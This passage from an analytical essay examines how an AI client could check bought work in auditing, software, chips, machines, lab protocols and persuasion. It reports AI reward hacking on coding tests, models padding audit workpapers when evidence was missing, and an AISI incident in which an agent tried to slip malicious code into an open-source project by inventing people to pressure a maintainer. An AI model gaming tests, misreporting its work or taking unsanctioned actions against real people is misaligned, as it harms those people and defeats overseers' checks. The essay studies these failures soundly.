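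Reviewing wasn't clearly easier than doing the work. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time when it started with a blank workpaper, but 62% when it corrected somebody else's. GPT-6 Astra fell from 44% to 33%. The four models that were best at doing the work all did worse as reviewers, while the six weaker ones did slightly better. Each model reviewed each workpaper only once, so most of these differences could be chance. The drops would make sense, though, if errors in a finished paper are easy to overlook.

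These results don't give a false acceptance rate, because the reviewers had to repair the work, not just accept or reject it. The criteria covered selected parts of each workpaper, and Huang, Babu and colleagues warn that a workpaper that passed could contain errors elsewhere. They invented the companies and didn't score parts where the files were missing information or contradicted each other. The models couldn't ask a bank or customer for more evidence, which real auditors do over several weeks, and nobody was trying to deceive the reviewers.

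A dishonest supplier who controlled the documents could exploit some of the models' mistakes. Models sometimes checked whether customers had paid by looking at a report from the company under audit instead of the bank statement. If evidence was missing, they sometimes filled in the workpaper with whatever they had instead of saying that they couldn't do the test. On average, models passed 95% of the time when testing whether a list of accounting entries was complete, but only 8% on revenue and 4% on money that customers owed.

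The AI agents' median times were between 7 and 12 minutes per workpaper, while the auditors estimated that the same work would take 2 to 12 hours by hand, not counting senior review or corrections. Huang, Babu and colleagues found that the agents wrote too much about how they reached an answer and too little about what the evidence showed, so their work took more effort to review.

### What each check costs

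| Step | Completed transfer | Company accounts | Trading strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to believe | The money has arrived and will stay | Nothing important is wrong | The strategy will go on making money |
| Cheapest useful check | Look up the balance, which tests only whether the money has arrived | Compare entries with evidence from outsiders | Measure returns made after delivery |
| Money | Almost nothing | Probably a few dollars per workpaper for an AI, or hours of an auditor's pay | Little if the trades are simulated, but possible losses if they are real |
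| Feedback delay | Seconds to days for arrival, months or longer for reversal | Hours to weeks | About 8 years at a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 31 at 0.5 |
| Expertise | Almost none | An auditor's training | Statistics, plus enough knowledge of trading to spot hidden risks |
| Exposure | Low | Higher if outsiders have to confirm the records | Low if the trades are simulated |
| False acceptance | Close to zero for arrival, unknown for staying | 17 of 45 workpapers still had errors after the best AI review | 2.5% of worthless strategies, but a 92% chance that at least one of 100 passes |
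| False rejection | Close to zero | Unknown | 20% of good strategies |
| Room for the supplier to cheat | Small for arrival, larger if he hides where the money came from | Large if he supplies the evidence | Large |

A client that is bad at investing could leave its money in a bank or buy a fund that holds shares in the whole market, rather than pay for a trading strategy. It would give up the chance of better returns. It can't avoid transfers, though, because it has to receive money before it can pay anyone.

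## Software and physical engineering

An AI that couldn't write a database, design a chip or build a pump might order one. It can test all three, but some tests take far longer than others. A computer can run a program ten thousand times overnight, while a pump meant to last a year may have to run for about a year before anyone knows whether it does.

### What passing the tests proves

Programmers check software mainly with automated tests. A test runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For a program that calculates parking charges, one test might enter a stay of two hours and check that the charge is $4. A computer can often run a whole collection of tests, called a test suite, in minutes. A client with a good suite can check the software by running the tests instead of reading the code.

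Each passed test shows that the program gave the right answer on one input, but the client usually needs more than this. The program might overcharge for a stay that runs past midnight, if no test covered one. It might let a stranger read customers' card numbers, which no test suite can rule out. The code might be so tangled that adding a second car park means starting again. The program might also do everything the client asked for and still charge the staff, because the client forgot to say that they park free.

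*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) argues that checking software has become harder than writing it, because AI agents now write complex programs easily and every check only approximates what the user wants. It judges checks by how cheaply they run at scale, how much of the user's intent they cover, and how well they resist attempts to fool them. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool but cover little of the intent. AI judges cover more but are easier to fool. Human experts cover the intent well and are hard to fool, but they cost too much to use at scale. That expense matters less to a client that needs one verdict on one program than to the Qwen Team, which needs huge numbers of verdicts to train a model.

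For work that is hard to test automatically, such as the look and feel of a web page, trying it out still seems to work better than inspecting it. When the Qwen Team trained models with an AI judge that read the code and looked at screenshots, the models learned to write increasingly long code to get higher scores. This didn't happen when the judge scored recordings of a browser clicking through the finished page.

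### Faulty tests

Two audits by OpenAI suggest that even well-funded experts find it hard to write good tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model gets a problem report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its change solves the problem. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 coding problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One test required a function called get_annotation, so it failed any solution that used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond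 those in the description. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, and these tend to have more faulty tests. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500. Their tests mostly err by rejecting correct work, so a client relying on such tests would pay for more attempts than it needed.

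OpenAI recommended switching to a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a process that relied heavily on AI agents flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

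Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-based process did so in only 4.1%. A client that asked AI agents to review its tests might therefore miss the faults that would hurt it most, those that lead it to accept incomplete work.

The Qwen Team measured how well an AI judge could tell whether tests for a task matched the task's instructions. The judge's best F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often those findings are right, was 81% when it could see a correct solution and 79% when it couldn't. A client buying something new has no correct solution to show the judge.

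### Passing without doing the work

A supplier may also pass the tests by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The Qwen Team trained a model to pass tests and examined its attempts on three benchmarks. The model passed on 69% of attempts, but monitoring software flagged a suspicious shortcut in about two-fifths of those passes. When the team penalised shortcuts during training, flagged passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of all attempts, and clean passes rose from 40% to 61%.

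Some of these shortcuts, such as looking up an existing solution, would be cheating in an exam but wouldn't hurt a client that wants working software. The client would be worse off if the supplier edited the tests, or wrote code that did little more than pass the tests it could see. In a separate analysis, the Qwen Team's automated review found signs of this second trick in 30% of the training attempts it examined. A client can protect itself by keeping some tests private and running them on its own machine.

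### Would anyone use code that passes?

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who wrote them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

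The reasons ranged from poor style to failing to solve the problem. A client that will run a program only once can ignore poor style, so less than half of the work would be bad for that client. The models also had only one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's models might do better.

METR found few cases of tests rejecting valid work. Maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work in only one case. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because that audit concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing.

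A client can test whether software is maintainable by ordering changes to it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has an agent make a series of changes to its own earlier code. Each step has its own tests, and most of these also check what the agent built before, so it generally can't pass by breaking its earlier work. A client could buy software in stages in the same way. It wouldn't need to judge the quality of the code, but it would have to pay for each stage.

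The client's unstated wishes are harder to test for. The Qwen Team had an AI model label about 536,000 rounds of conversation between senior software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the engineers' messages expressed dissatisfaction, and in about a fifth of those cases the assistant had misunderstood the request. A client that can't program would probably explain itself less clearly than these engineers did.

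### The Bun port

Tests work much better when somebody has already written a thorough suite. Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The translation added more than a million lines, far too many for one person to read carefully.

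However, Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, so the same suite could check both versions. On one operating system, the suite made about 1.39 million comparisons across 60,000 tests. Sumner accepted the port after 11 days, when every test passed on every platform. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, which would have cost $600,000 if each earned $200,000.

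The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and broke. In one, a necessary instruction sat inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of the version that users receive. In another, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit that limit, although the test suite hadn't. Sumner's team has fixed all 19.

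That is one known regression for every 28,000 lines of the original, but there could be others nobody has noticed. After accepting the port, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. The team was already fuzzing Bun, which means feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any break it. It then added fuzzing of every parser, the parts of Bun that read code and other structured text. After 100 billion runs, the new fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes.

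Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so outside evidence is useful. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the number of an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using the port.

A port is much easier to check than a new program, because the old version supplies the right answers, which somebody would otherwise have to decide. The $165,000 doesn't include the years of work Bun's developers had put into their test suite. Sumner also knew the code extremely well. He planned the translation with Claude, changed the agents' instructions when the agents went wrong, and made sure the tests were running. A client with a capability gap in software could have run the same suite but would have struggled to do the work Sumner did.

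### Formal proof

Tests check particular inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every input. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program always meets it. A proof checker such as Lean confirms each step, so the client doesn't need to understand the proof or trust its author. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the supplier only has to find a proof for one program and can write that program with the proof in mind.

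The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, or roughly nine times as much effort. About nine of those 20 years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Without them the ratio is five to one, and the team expected it to be about three to one for a second kernel. seL4 has about 27 lines of proof for each line of code, but Microkerneldude's *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), a blog post by one of seL4's creators, argues that line counts are a poor measure of effort.

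The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and porting the kernel to another type of processor. Many were simple slips such as typos, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure.

If a supplier provides the proof, the client can check it using computer time, but the client still needs the right specification. The first version of seL4's specification took about four months of one person's time, or about 15% of the time spent on the kernel. The team then made about 300 changes to it during the first stage of the proof, partly to fix mistakes in the design. Wentworth has remarked that stating precisely what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the code. That may be too pessimistic for seL4, but experts in operating systems wrote its specification. A client without that expertise could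 easily ask for the wrong thing and receive a valid proof that the program does it.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that seL4 stops one program from learning another's secrets. They say that it isn't an "iron-clad statement of security". The proof doesn't model time, so it can't rule out a program learning something from how long an operation takes. It also assumes a correctly configured system.

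AI systems may make proofs much cheaper to produce. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with AI would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. By comparison, 20 person-years of human work at $200,000 a year would cost $4 million. The AI estimate assumes an average of $12.60 per goal, which is what one AI system spent per problem on other benchmarks. That system solved only 54% of the problems on one of them. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a small model that can run on a company's own computers proved 341 of seL4's theorems. However, people had already written the statements it had to prove, and cheaper proofs would not make it easier for a client to know what to ask for.

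### Chips

A programmer can often fix a mistake in minutes, but a chip company has to manufacture the chip again. Producing the first batch of an advanced chip takes several months, and the masks that print its circuits can cost millions of dollars, so engineers spend a long time simulating a design before they send it to the factory.

A detailed simulation of a large chip might run at 100 clock cycles a second, while the finished chip runs at a billion or more. Simulating one second of the chip's operation would therefore take about 116 days. Specialised machines called emulators can run at around a million cycles a second, which cuts this to about 17 minutes, but they are very expensive.

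Intel's checks missed a flaw in its original Pentium processor, which gave slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion random divisions because a table inside it had missing entries. Intel took a charge of $475 million in 1994, largely to replace the chips. Engineers would have had to test about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of hitting the flaw. The finished chip could do that many in under five hours, but a simulation running at 100 cycles a second would need more than 300 years. Engineers can simulate the division circuit alone much faster, and chip companies now often use formal proof to check this kind of circuit.

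Even so, most designs don't work as intended the first time. In Siemens's 2024 industry survey, conducted by Wilson Research Group, only 14% of custom chip projects went into production without first manufacturing a corrected version, down from about a quarter two years earlier. Siemens sells software for checking chip designs, so it benefits if checking looks difficult, and some corrections are small. But these were professional teams, and they typically spent around half of the project on checking, which puts the checking ratio near 1, compared with about a quarter for ordinary office work.

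A client with a capability gap in chip design would have little reason to expect better results. It could buy existing chips, or use reprogrammable ones called FPGAs, which are slower but can run a new design within hours. An FPGA lets the client test a design before paying a factory to make it, but doesn't show how fast the final chip will run or how much power it will use.

### Parts and machines

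A machinist can measure a metal part in minutes. An AI can pay an independent laboratory to do this, but the supplier could send only its best parts unless the AI chooses the laboratory and the laboratory picks the parts at random. Correct dimensions don't prove that the part is made of the right metal. A handheld X-ray analyser can identify many alloys in seconds, but it can't show whether the metal was hardened properly.

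Buyers often rely on the supplier's certificate instead. In 2017 the Japanese metals company Kobe Steel admitted that its staff had falsified inspection data for products sold to about 500 companies. They included carmakers and aircraft manufacturers, which have far more engineering skill than a client that can't make the part.

Testing how long a part will last takes much more time. Metal can crack after many loads that are each far too weak to break it, which is called fatigue, and a crack may take millions of loads to appear. A machine that applies 50 loads a second can apply ten million in just over two days, but at one load a second the test takes 116 days.

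### Why reliability takes 300 trials

Suppose a client wants to know that fewer than 1% of a supplier's pumps will fail within 1,000 hours. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n pumps in a trial survive is (1 − p)^n. The client wants a trial large enough that a failure rate of 1% would produce no failures at most 5% of the time:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

This gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the client needs 299 pumps and no failures. There is an easy approximation, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small:

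n ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, a client that sees no failures in n trials can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A client that can accept a 10% failure rate therefore needs only about 30 trials without a failure, but one that needs 0.1% has to run about 3,000. Showing that a pump fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials with no failures, or about 470 if one pump fails.

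The test also rejects many good designs. A pump with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the client allows, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

If each pump costs $200, the client needs about $60,000 worth of pumps for the test. The test would take six weeks if the client had room to run them all at once, but 34 years if it ran them one after another. Not counting labour and electricity, the checking ratio would be about 300 if the client wanted only one pump and about 0.03 if it wanted 10,000.

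The client can sometimes test fewer pumps for longer. If pumps fail at a constant rate, 100 pumps running for 3,000 hours give the same evidence as 300 running for 1,000. If they fail because they wear out, the risk rises with age, so running each pump for longer gives much more evidence than adding pumps. Engineers often describe this with a Weibull distribution, in which the expected number of failures is proportional to a power of the running time. If that power is 3, a trial that lasts three times as long needs only a 27th as many pumps, so 12 would be enough. But the client has to know the power, and guessing too high would make it accept bad pumps.

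A trial can also mislead if the test item differs from the ones in use. In 1953 the aircraft maker de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a section of its Comet airliner, which survived about 18,000 cycles before it failed. The following year, two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights. Investigators concluded that the test section had become more resistant to fatigue because de Havilland had earlier put it under much higher pressure to check its strength. The test misled expert engineers even though nobody had tried to cheat.

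A client can avoid much of this expense by buying a pump that thousands of people already use, because that amounts to a very large trial. The client doesn't have this option if it needs a new kind of machine.

### What each check costs

| Step | Software | Chip design | Machine or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to believe | It does its job, including in cases nobody tested | It will work once a factory makes it | It works and will go on working |
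| Cheapest useful check | Run tests that the supplier hasn't seen | Simulate it, then try it on an FPGA | Measure it, then run many samples |
| Money | Little to run a suite, but a lot to write a good one | About as much as the design | Little for measurements, about $60,000 for the pumps in the example |
| Feedback delay | Minutes for tests, months for rare faults | Months, plus several more for manufacture | Minutes for measurements, weeks to years for reliability |
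| Expertise | Enough to decide what the right answers are | Close to a chip designer's | Little for measurements, more for planning a realistic trial |
| Exposure | Low on the client's own computer | Low in simulation, higher once a factory sees the design | Higher, because laboratories handle the object |
| False acceptance | Maintainers would refuse about half of the AI changes that passed | In 2024, 86% of projects needed a corrected version | 5% for a design that fails 1% of the time |
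| False rejection | Low in METR's small check, high with faulty tests | Unknown | 26% for a design that fails 0.1% of the time |
| Room for the supplier to cheat | Large if he can see or change the tests | Large, because simulation covers so little | Large if he chooses the samples or writes the certificate |

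## Biology and laboratory work

A laboratory protocol is a set of written instructions for an experiment. An AI that was weak in biology might buy one, or pay a laboratory to follow one and send back the results. The AI could read the protocol in seconds, but usually the only way to find out whether a laboratory following it will get the stated result is for somebody to follow it. Experts who tried this with published cancer research took an average of nearly four years per study.

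### Why reading a protocol isn't enough

A sourdough recipe can be correct in every line and still produce a flat loaf. It may say to leave the dough until it doubles but not how warm the kitchen should be, and it assumes a healthy starter, the live culture that makes the dough rise. An experienced baker would notice that the dough felt wrong and wait another hour, but someone with only the recipe wouldn't know to.

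Laboratory protocols also leave out details that can affect the result, such as the temperature of the room, which company sold an ingredient, and how steady the technician's hands are. Cells change over time, so two laboratories whose protocols name the same cells may be using rather different ones.

Some of what is missing is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people seldom write down because it is hard to put into words. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories or in the field and didn't think AI could match this knowledge. One example is a physicist who handles delicate capsules by feel. The opinions of 12 people are weak evidence about what AI can do. Still, a client can't get information from a document that leaves it out.

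AI models also have trouble with what the document does contain. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has 149 questions based on cases in which scientists adapted a published protocol to their own experiment. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at questions that depended on tacit knowledge. Claude Opus 5 still missed about a quarter of the marks when only the best of ten attempts counted, and a client would do that well only if it could tell which attempt was best.

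The scores probably understate how well the models handle routine changes, because the researchers chose difficult questions. No human experts took the test for comparison, and nobody tried the answers in a laboratory.

### What a client can check without running the experiment

A client can still catch some faults with little effort. If a protocol for a litre of 0.9% salt solution lists 90 grams of salt instead of 9, a simple program can catch the error. It can also flag a step that uses something missing from the ingredient list.

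DNA sequences are easy to check too. If a client orders DNA carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein, a second laboratory can return its sequence within a day or two for perhaps $10 to $20, and a program can compare every letter with the order. A correct sequence doesn't prove that cells will make the protein or that it will glow.

Many laboratories use robots to move small amounts of liquid between containers. The script that controls the robot can run without any error message and still ruin the experiment, for example by contaminating a sample. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check scripts for a low-cost robot against 22 rules that a careful scientist would apply. They planted one error in each of 13 scripts and added 11 supposedly correct ones from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library.

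All five models caught all 13 planted errors. They also correctly flagged two of the 11 supposedly correct scripts, because the manufacturer's tutorials contained a mistake. Each model wrongly flagged between one and three of the remaining nine scripts. GPT-4o took about 6 seconds per script, and a free model that was slightly more accurate took about 57.

Without the rules, the models still caught every planted error, but four of the five also flagged six to eight of the nine good scripts, so a client relying on any of those four would have rejected most of the good work it received. Someone with the relevant skill has to write the rules, but one set can cover many scripts. The planted errors may have been fairly easy to spot, since the models caught them all even without the rules, and a subtler mistake might get through.

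A robot can also fail while running a correct script. Setty and colleagues used a webcam and software to detect when a robot hadn't picked up or released liquid properly. In recorded tests, the software caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal transfers. In live tests with coloured dyes, it caught an incomplete release in three of five runs for each dye, or in all five if an AI model examined every transfer. With water, it caught none of the five, and the AI model caught only one, because clear liquid in a clear tip was hardly visible on camera.

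An AI client with no body would depend heavily on cameras like this one. More expensive robots, which cost between $100,000 and $300,000, use pressure sensors to monitor their own transfers.

### What it takes to run the experiment

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology gives the best figures on what it takes to check a published protocol by following it. From 2013 to 2020, researchers tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012, and completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains what happened to the rest.

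The team lost most of the experiments before laboratory work began. It dropped 83 after corresponding with the original authors, often because of cost or missing materials. It submitted detailed plans for 97 of the remaining 110 to expert reviewers, and 87 passed. Laboratories started 76 of these and finished 50.

None of the 193 experiments was described completely enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the authors for help. The team also needed to know how large the original effects were to decide how many samples or animals to use, but the data for this were public for only 4 experiments. Authors supplied raw data or summaries for another 58 when asked, and no data for the other 131. They were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but gave no help or didn't reply for 32%.

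For 136 experiments, the team needed a key material that nobody sold or stored for general use, and the original authors offered to share it for 94 of them. One group agreed to send a piece of DNA, but the paperwork was still unfinished more than a year later, so the team had to make its own.

Expert reviewers had approved every plan, yet 51 of the 76 experiments that laboratories started needed changes after work began. The laboratories made all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51.

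| Phase | Average length in weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the experiments and writing the plan | 30 |
| Expert review of the plan | 19 |
| Preparing the laboratory work | 12 |
| Running the experiments | 90 |
| Analysing and writing up the results | 24 |
| Expert review of the results | 22 |
| Total | 197 |

The team budgeted $25,000 per paper. The experiments cost an average of $52,574 per replication study and $1,524,640 in total, according to the cost appendix of *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. That is about $30,500 for each of the 50 completed experiments, including money spent on experiments the team later abandoned. It doesn't include administrative staff, donated materials or the discounts that some laboratories gave.

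Repeating an experiment means doing the work again, so the checking ratio is probably around 1, although the original costs are unknown. The ratio is much higher if the client buys only a written protocol. If a supplier charged $1,000 for the protocol and a trial cost $30,500, the ratio would be about 30.

Checking could be easier for an AI client. It wouldn't need to publish anything, so it could skip both reviews and save about 41 weeks. A supplier who wants to be paid has more reason to answer questions than a scientist who published a paper years ago. Reporting standards have also improved since 2012. But the people checking these protocols were experts working openly with professional laboratories, and nobody was deliberately trying to fool them.

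### What a failed trial proves

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of the 50 repeat experiments with the originals. A single experiment often measured several effects, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours and whether it prolonged survival. The team could judge 112 effects by five criteria, and 46% of these met at least three. Among the effects that the original papers had reported as real, the median effect size was 85% smaller in the repeats.

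If those original results had been accurate, about 87% of the repeats should have found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Only 43% did, even though the original papers were influential and had passed peer review.

Even so, a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong. The second laboratory may have unknowingly departed from the method, the result may depend on a condition that nobody has identified, or the trial may have been too small. The number of animals an experiment needs rises with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect 85% smaller takes about 44 times as many. The project planned its animal experiments with an average of 30 animals, and 44 times that is more than 1,300. A client that relied on a supplier's exaggerated figure could therefore run a trial that was far too small and reject a protocol that worked, though less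 well than claimed.

The skill of the people running the trial matters too. A client might hope to save money by hiring beginners and having an AI instruct them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial of something similar, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given a series of standard tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

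In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. These are too few successes to draw a firm conclusion. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI help runs from making success about a fifth as likely to making it nearly three times as likely. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Newer models might help more.

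This trial measured whether beginners could do the work, not whether they, or an AI, could tell good work from bad. It does suggest that beginners are a poor way to test a protocol. If about 6% of them succeed with a protocol that works, a client that tested it with one beginner would wrongly reject it about 94% of the time. The client would need to hire about 50 beginners to have a 95% chance of at least one success. That number depends on how hard the protocol is, and the client would still have to recognise a success. Skilled technicians would fail less often, but they charge more and are more likely to ask what the work is for.

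### What a successful trial leaves open

Errington and colleagues point out that a finding can be repeatable and still be wrong, because every repeat may copy the same flaw in the design. Suppose a gardener reports that a new fertiliser makes tomatoes grow faster, but her instructions tell readers to put the treated plants by the window. Gardeners who follow those instructions will see faster growth even if the fertiliser does nothing, because the treated plants get more sunlight.

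A client that only wants bigger tomatoes may not care why a protocol works. The reason matters when the client changes something, such as moving the plants to a greenhouse where every spot gets the same light. Without knowing the reason, the client can't predict which changes are safe, so it may need a new trial for each one.

Making more of something is one of those changes. A beer recipe that works in a bucket may taste different when brewed in a large tank, because the tank loses heat more slowly. One success is also weak evidence of how often the protocol will work, and the calculation that gave a figure of about 300 pumps applies to batches too.

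### Can automated laboratories cut the delay?

A cloud laboratory runs experiments that customers order over the internet. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each new experiment based on the results so far. Both would suit an AI client, which could place orders without meeting anyone.

Finding a laboratory is already quick. In the cancer project, which used a marketplace with contracts agreed in advance, getting a quote took six days on average. Even if software had done all the design, preparation and analysis instantly, and the team had skipped both reviews, the experiments would still have taken 90 weeks on average. Robots could cut some of that by working through the night and making fewer mistakes, but they can't make cells or animals grow faster.

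Automation helps more when each experiment is short and an instrument can read the result. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with an automated laboratory, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Beating the lowest previous cost took two months, or three rounds of about three weeks each. The final saving was 40%. The companies reported these figures themselves and tested only one protein. It glows, so an instrument could measure how much each mixture produced.

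Checking is harder when somebody has to interpret the result. A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes inorganic materials, reportedly produced 41 of its 58 target compounds. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) says later scrutiny raised questions about how the laboratory identified its products. If the identification is unreliable, the laboratory can report success quickly and still be wrong. Ding and colleagues also describe ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

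A client could save time by replacing a slow measurement with a fast one. In a metalwork example from *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026), a quick hardness test can predict how much force will pull a part apart, but it can miss hidden pores that make the part break early. Hur and Lee propose software that accepts the quick test when its prediction is fairly certain and orders the slow one otherwise. They haven't yet measured how much time this would save.

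Automated laboratories can probably cut the delay from months to weeks for some experiments, but there is little evidence that they can do the same for experiments like those in the cancer project. They also expose the client more, because a cloud laboratory has a record of every order and can refuse work that looks suspicious.

### A group that couldn't check its own work

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to make biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs what happened, partly from interviews with imprisoned members. The group released its biological material on several occasions, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

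Aum had money, its own premises and scientifically trained members, but it evidently used its product without establishing that it worked. The releases didn't settle the question either, because a failure could have come from the product or from how the group used it. Secrecy probably made checking harder, since the group couldn't ask outside experts to assess its work. An AI client with something to hide would have the same difficulty, though it might be better at keeping records and noticing its own mistakes. This is a single case, and the evidence comes partly from what members remembered years later.

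### What each check costs

| Step | DNA sequence | Robot script | Laboratory protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to believe | The DNA matches the order | The script does what the experiment needs | A laboratory that follows it gets the stated result |
| Cheapest useful check | Pay a second laboratory to read it | Have an AI model compare it with a list of rules | Pay a skilled laboratory to follow it |
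| Money | About $10 to $20 for a short piece | Probably cents, plus the cost of writing the rules | About $30,500 per completed experiment in the cancer project |
| Feedback delay | A day or two | 6 to 57 seconds | Weeks for quick experiments, 90 weeks on average in the cancer project |
| Expertise | Almost none | Enough to write the rules | Skilled staff, and often help from whoever wrote the protocol |
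| Exposure | Some, because the laboratory sees the sequence | Low | High, because the laboratory sees the whole project |
| False acceptance | Close to zero | None of the 13 planted errors | About 2.5% from chance alone, more if the design is flawed |
| False rejection | Close to zero | 1 to 3 of 9 good scripts | About 13% if the effect is as large as claimed, about 94% with one beginner |
| Room for the supplier to cheat | Small if the client chooses the second laboratory | Larger for mistakes that no rule covers | Large if he runs the trial himself |

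With these figures, the earlier formula gives a rough price for a protocol that has passed a trial. If half of the protocols on offer work, each protocol costs $1,000 and each trial costs $30,500, the client would pay about $70,000 per accepted protocol, nearly all of it for trials. About 3% of the accepted protocols would not work.

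## Persuasion and political strategy

An AI that is bad at dealing with people might pay someone to persuade them. How hard the work is to check depends on the goal. If the AI wants one person to sign a form, it can look at the form. If it wants leaflets to change a town's mind about a new road, it has to compare people who saw them with similar people who didn't. If it wants to win an election, it will know who won, but it can't rerun the election without the strategy it bought to see whether the strategy made a difference.

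### One person, one act

A client can often see for itself whether a named person did a specific thing, because the act itself is the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, recorded a real case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge for which AISI had deliberately given AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused.

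The agent did its own persuading, but a client that had hired someone to do it could also have checked the result with almost no effort, by seeing whether the project accepted the code. The exposure was much worse than in a software test, because nobody can rehearse on a copy of a real person. Somebody challenged the agent in public, and AISI later worked with GitHub, where this happened, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI cautions that it saw only a few such events, that its own set-up partly enabled them, and that it doesn't yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

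A refusal is also weak evidence about the persuader's skill. Suppose a good persuader succeeds with one stranger in five. A client that dismissed anyone who failed on the first attempt would dismiss this persuader 80% of the time. It would have to watch 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If each stranger had a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report over those 14 attempts would be 51%.

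Even if the person does what the AI wanted, the persuasion may not have worked. The person might have done the same thing without it, or might have reported the approach and be pretending to cooperate, like the defenders who let an intruder explore a decoy system.

### How many people a trial needs

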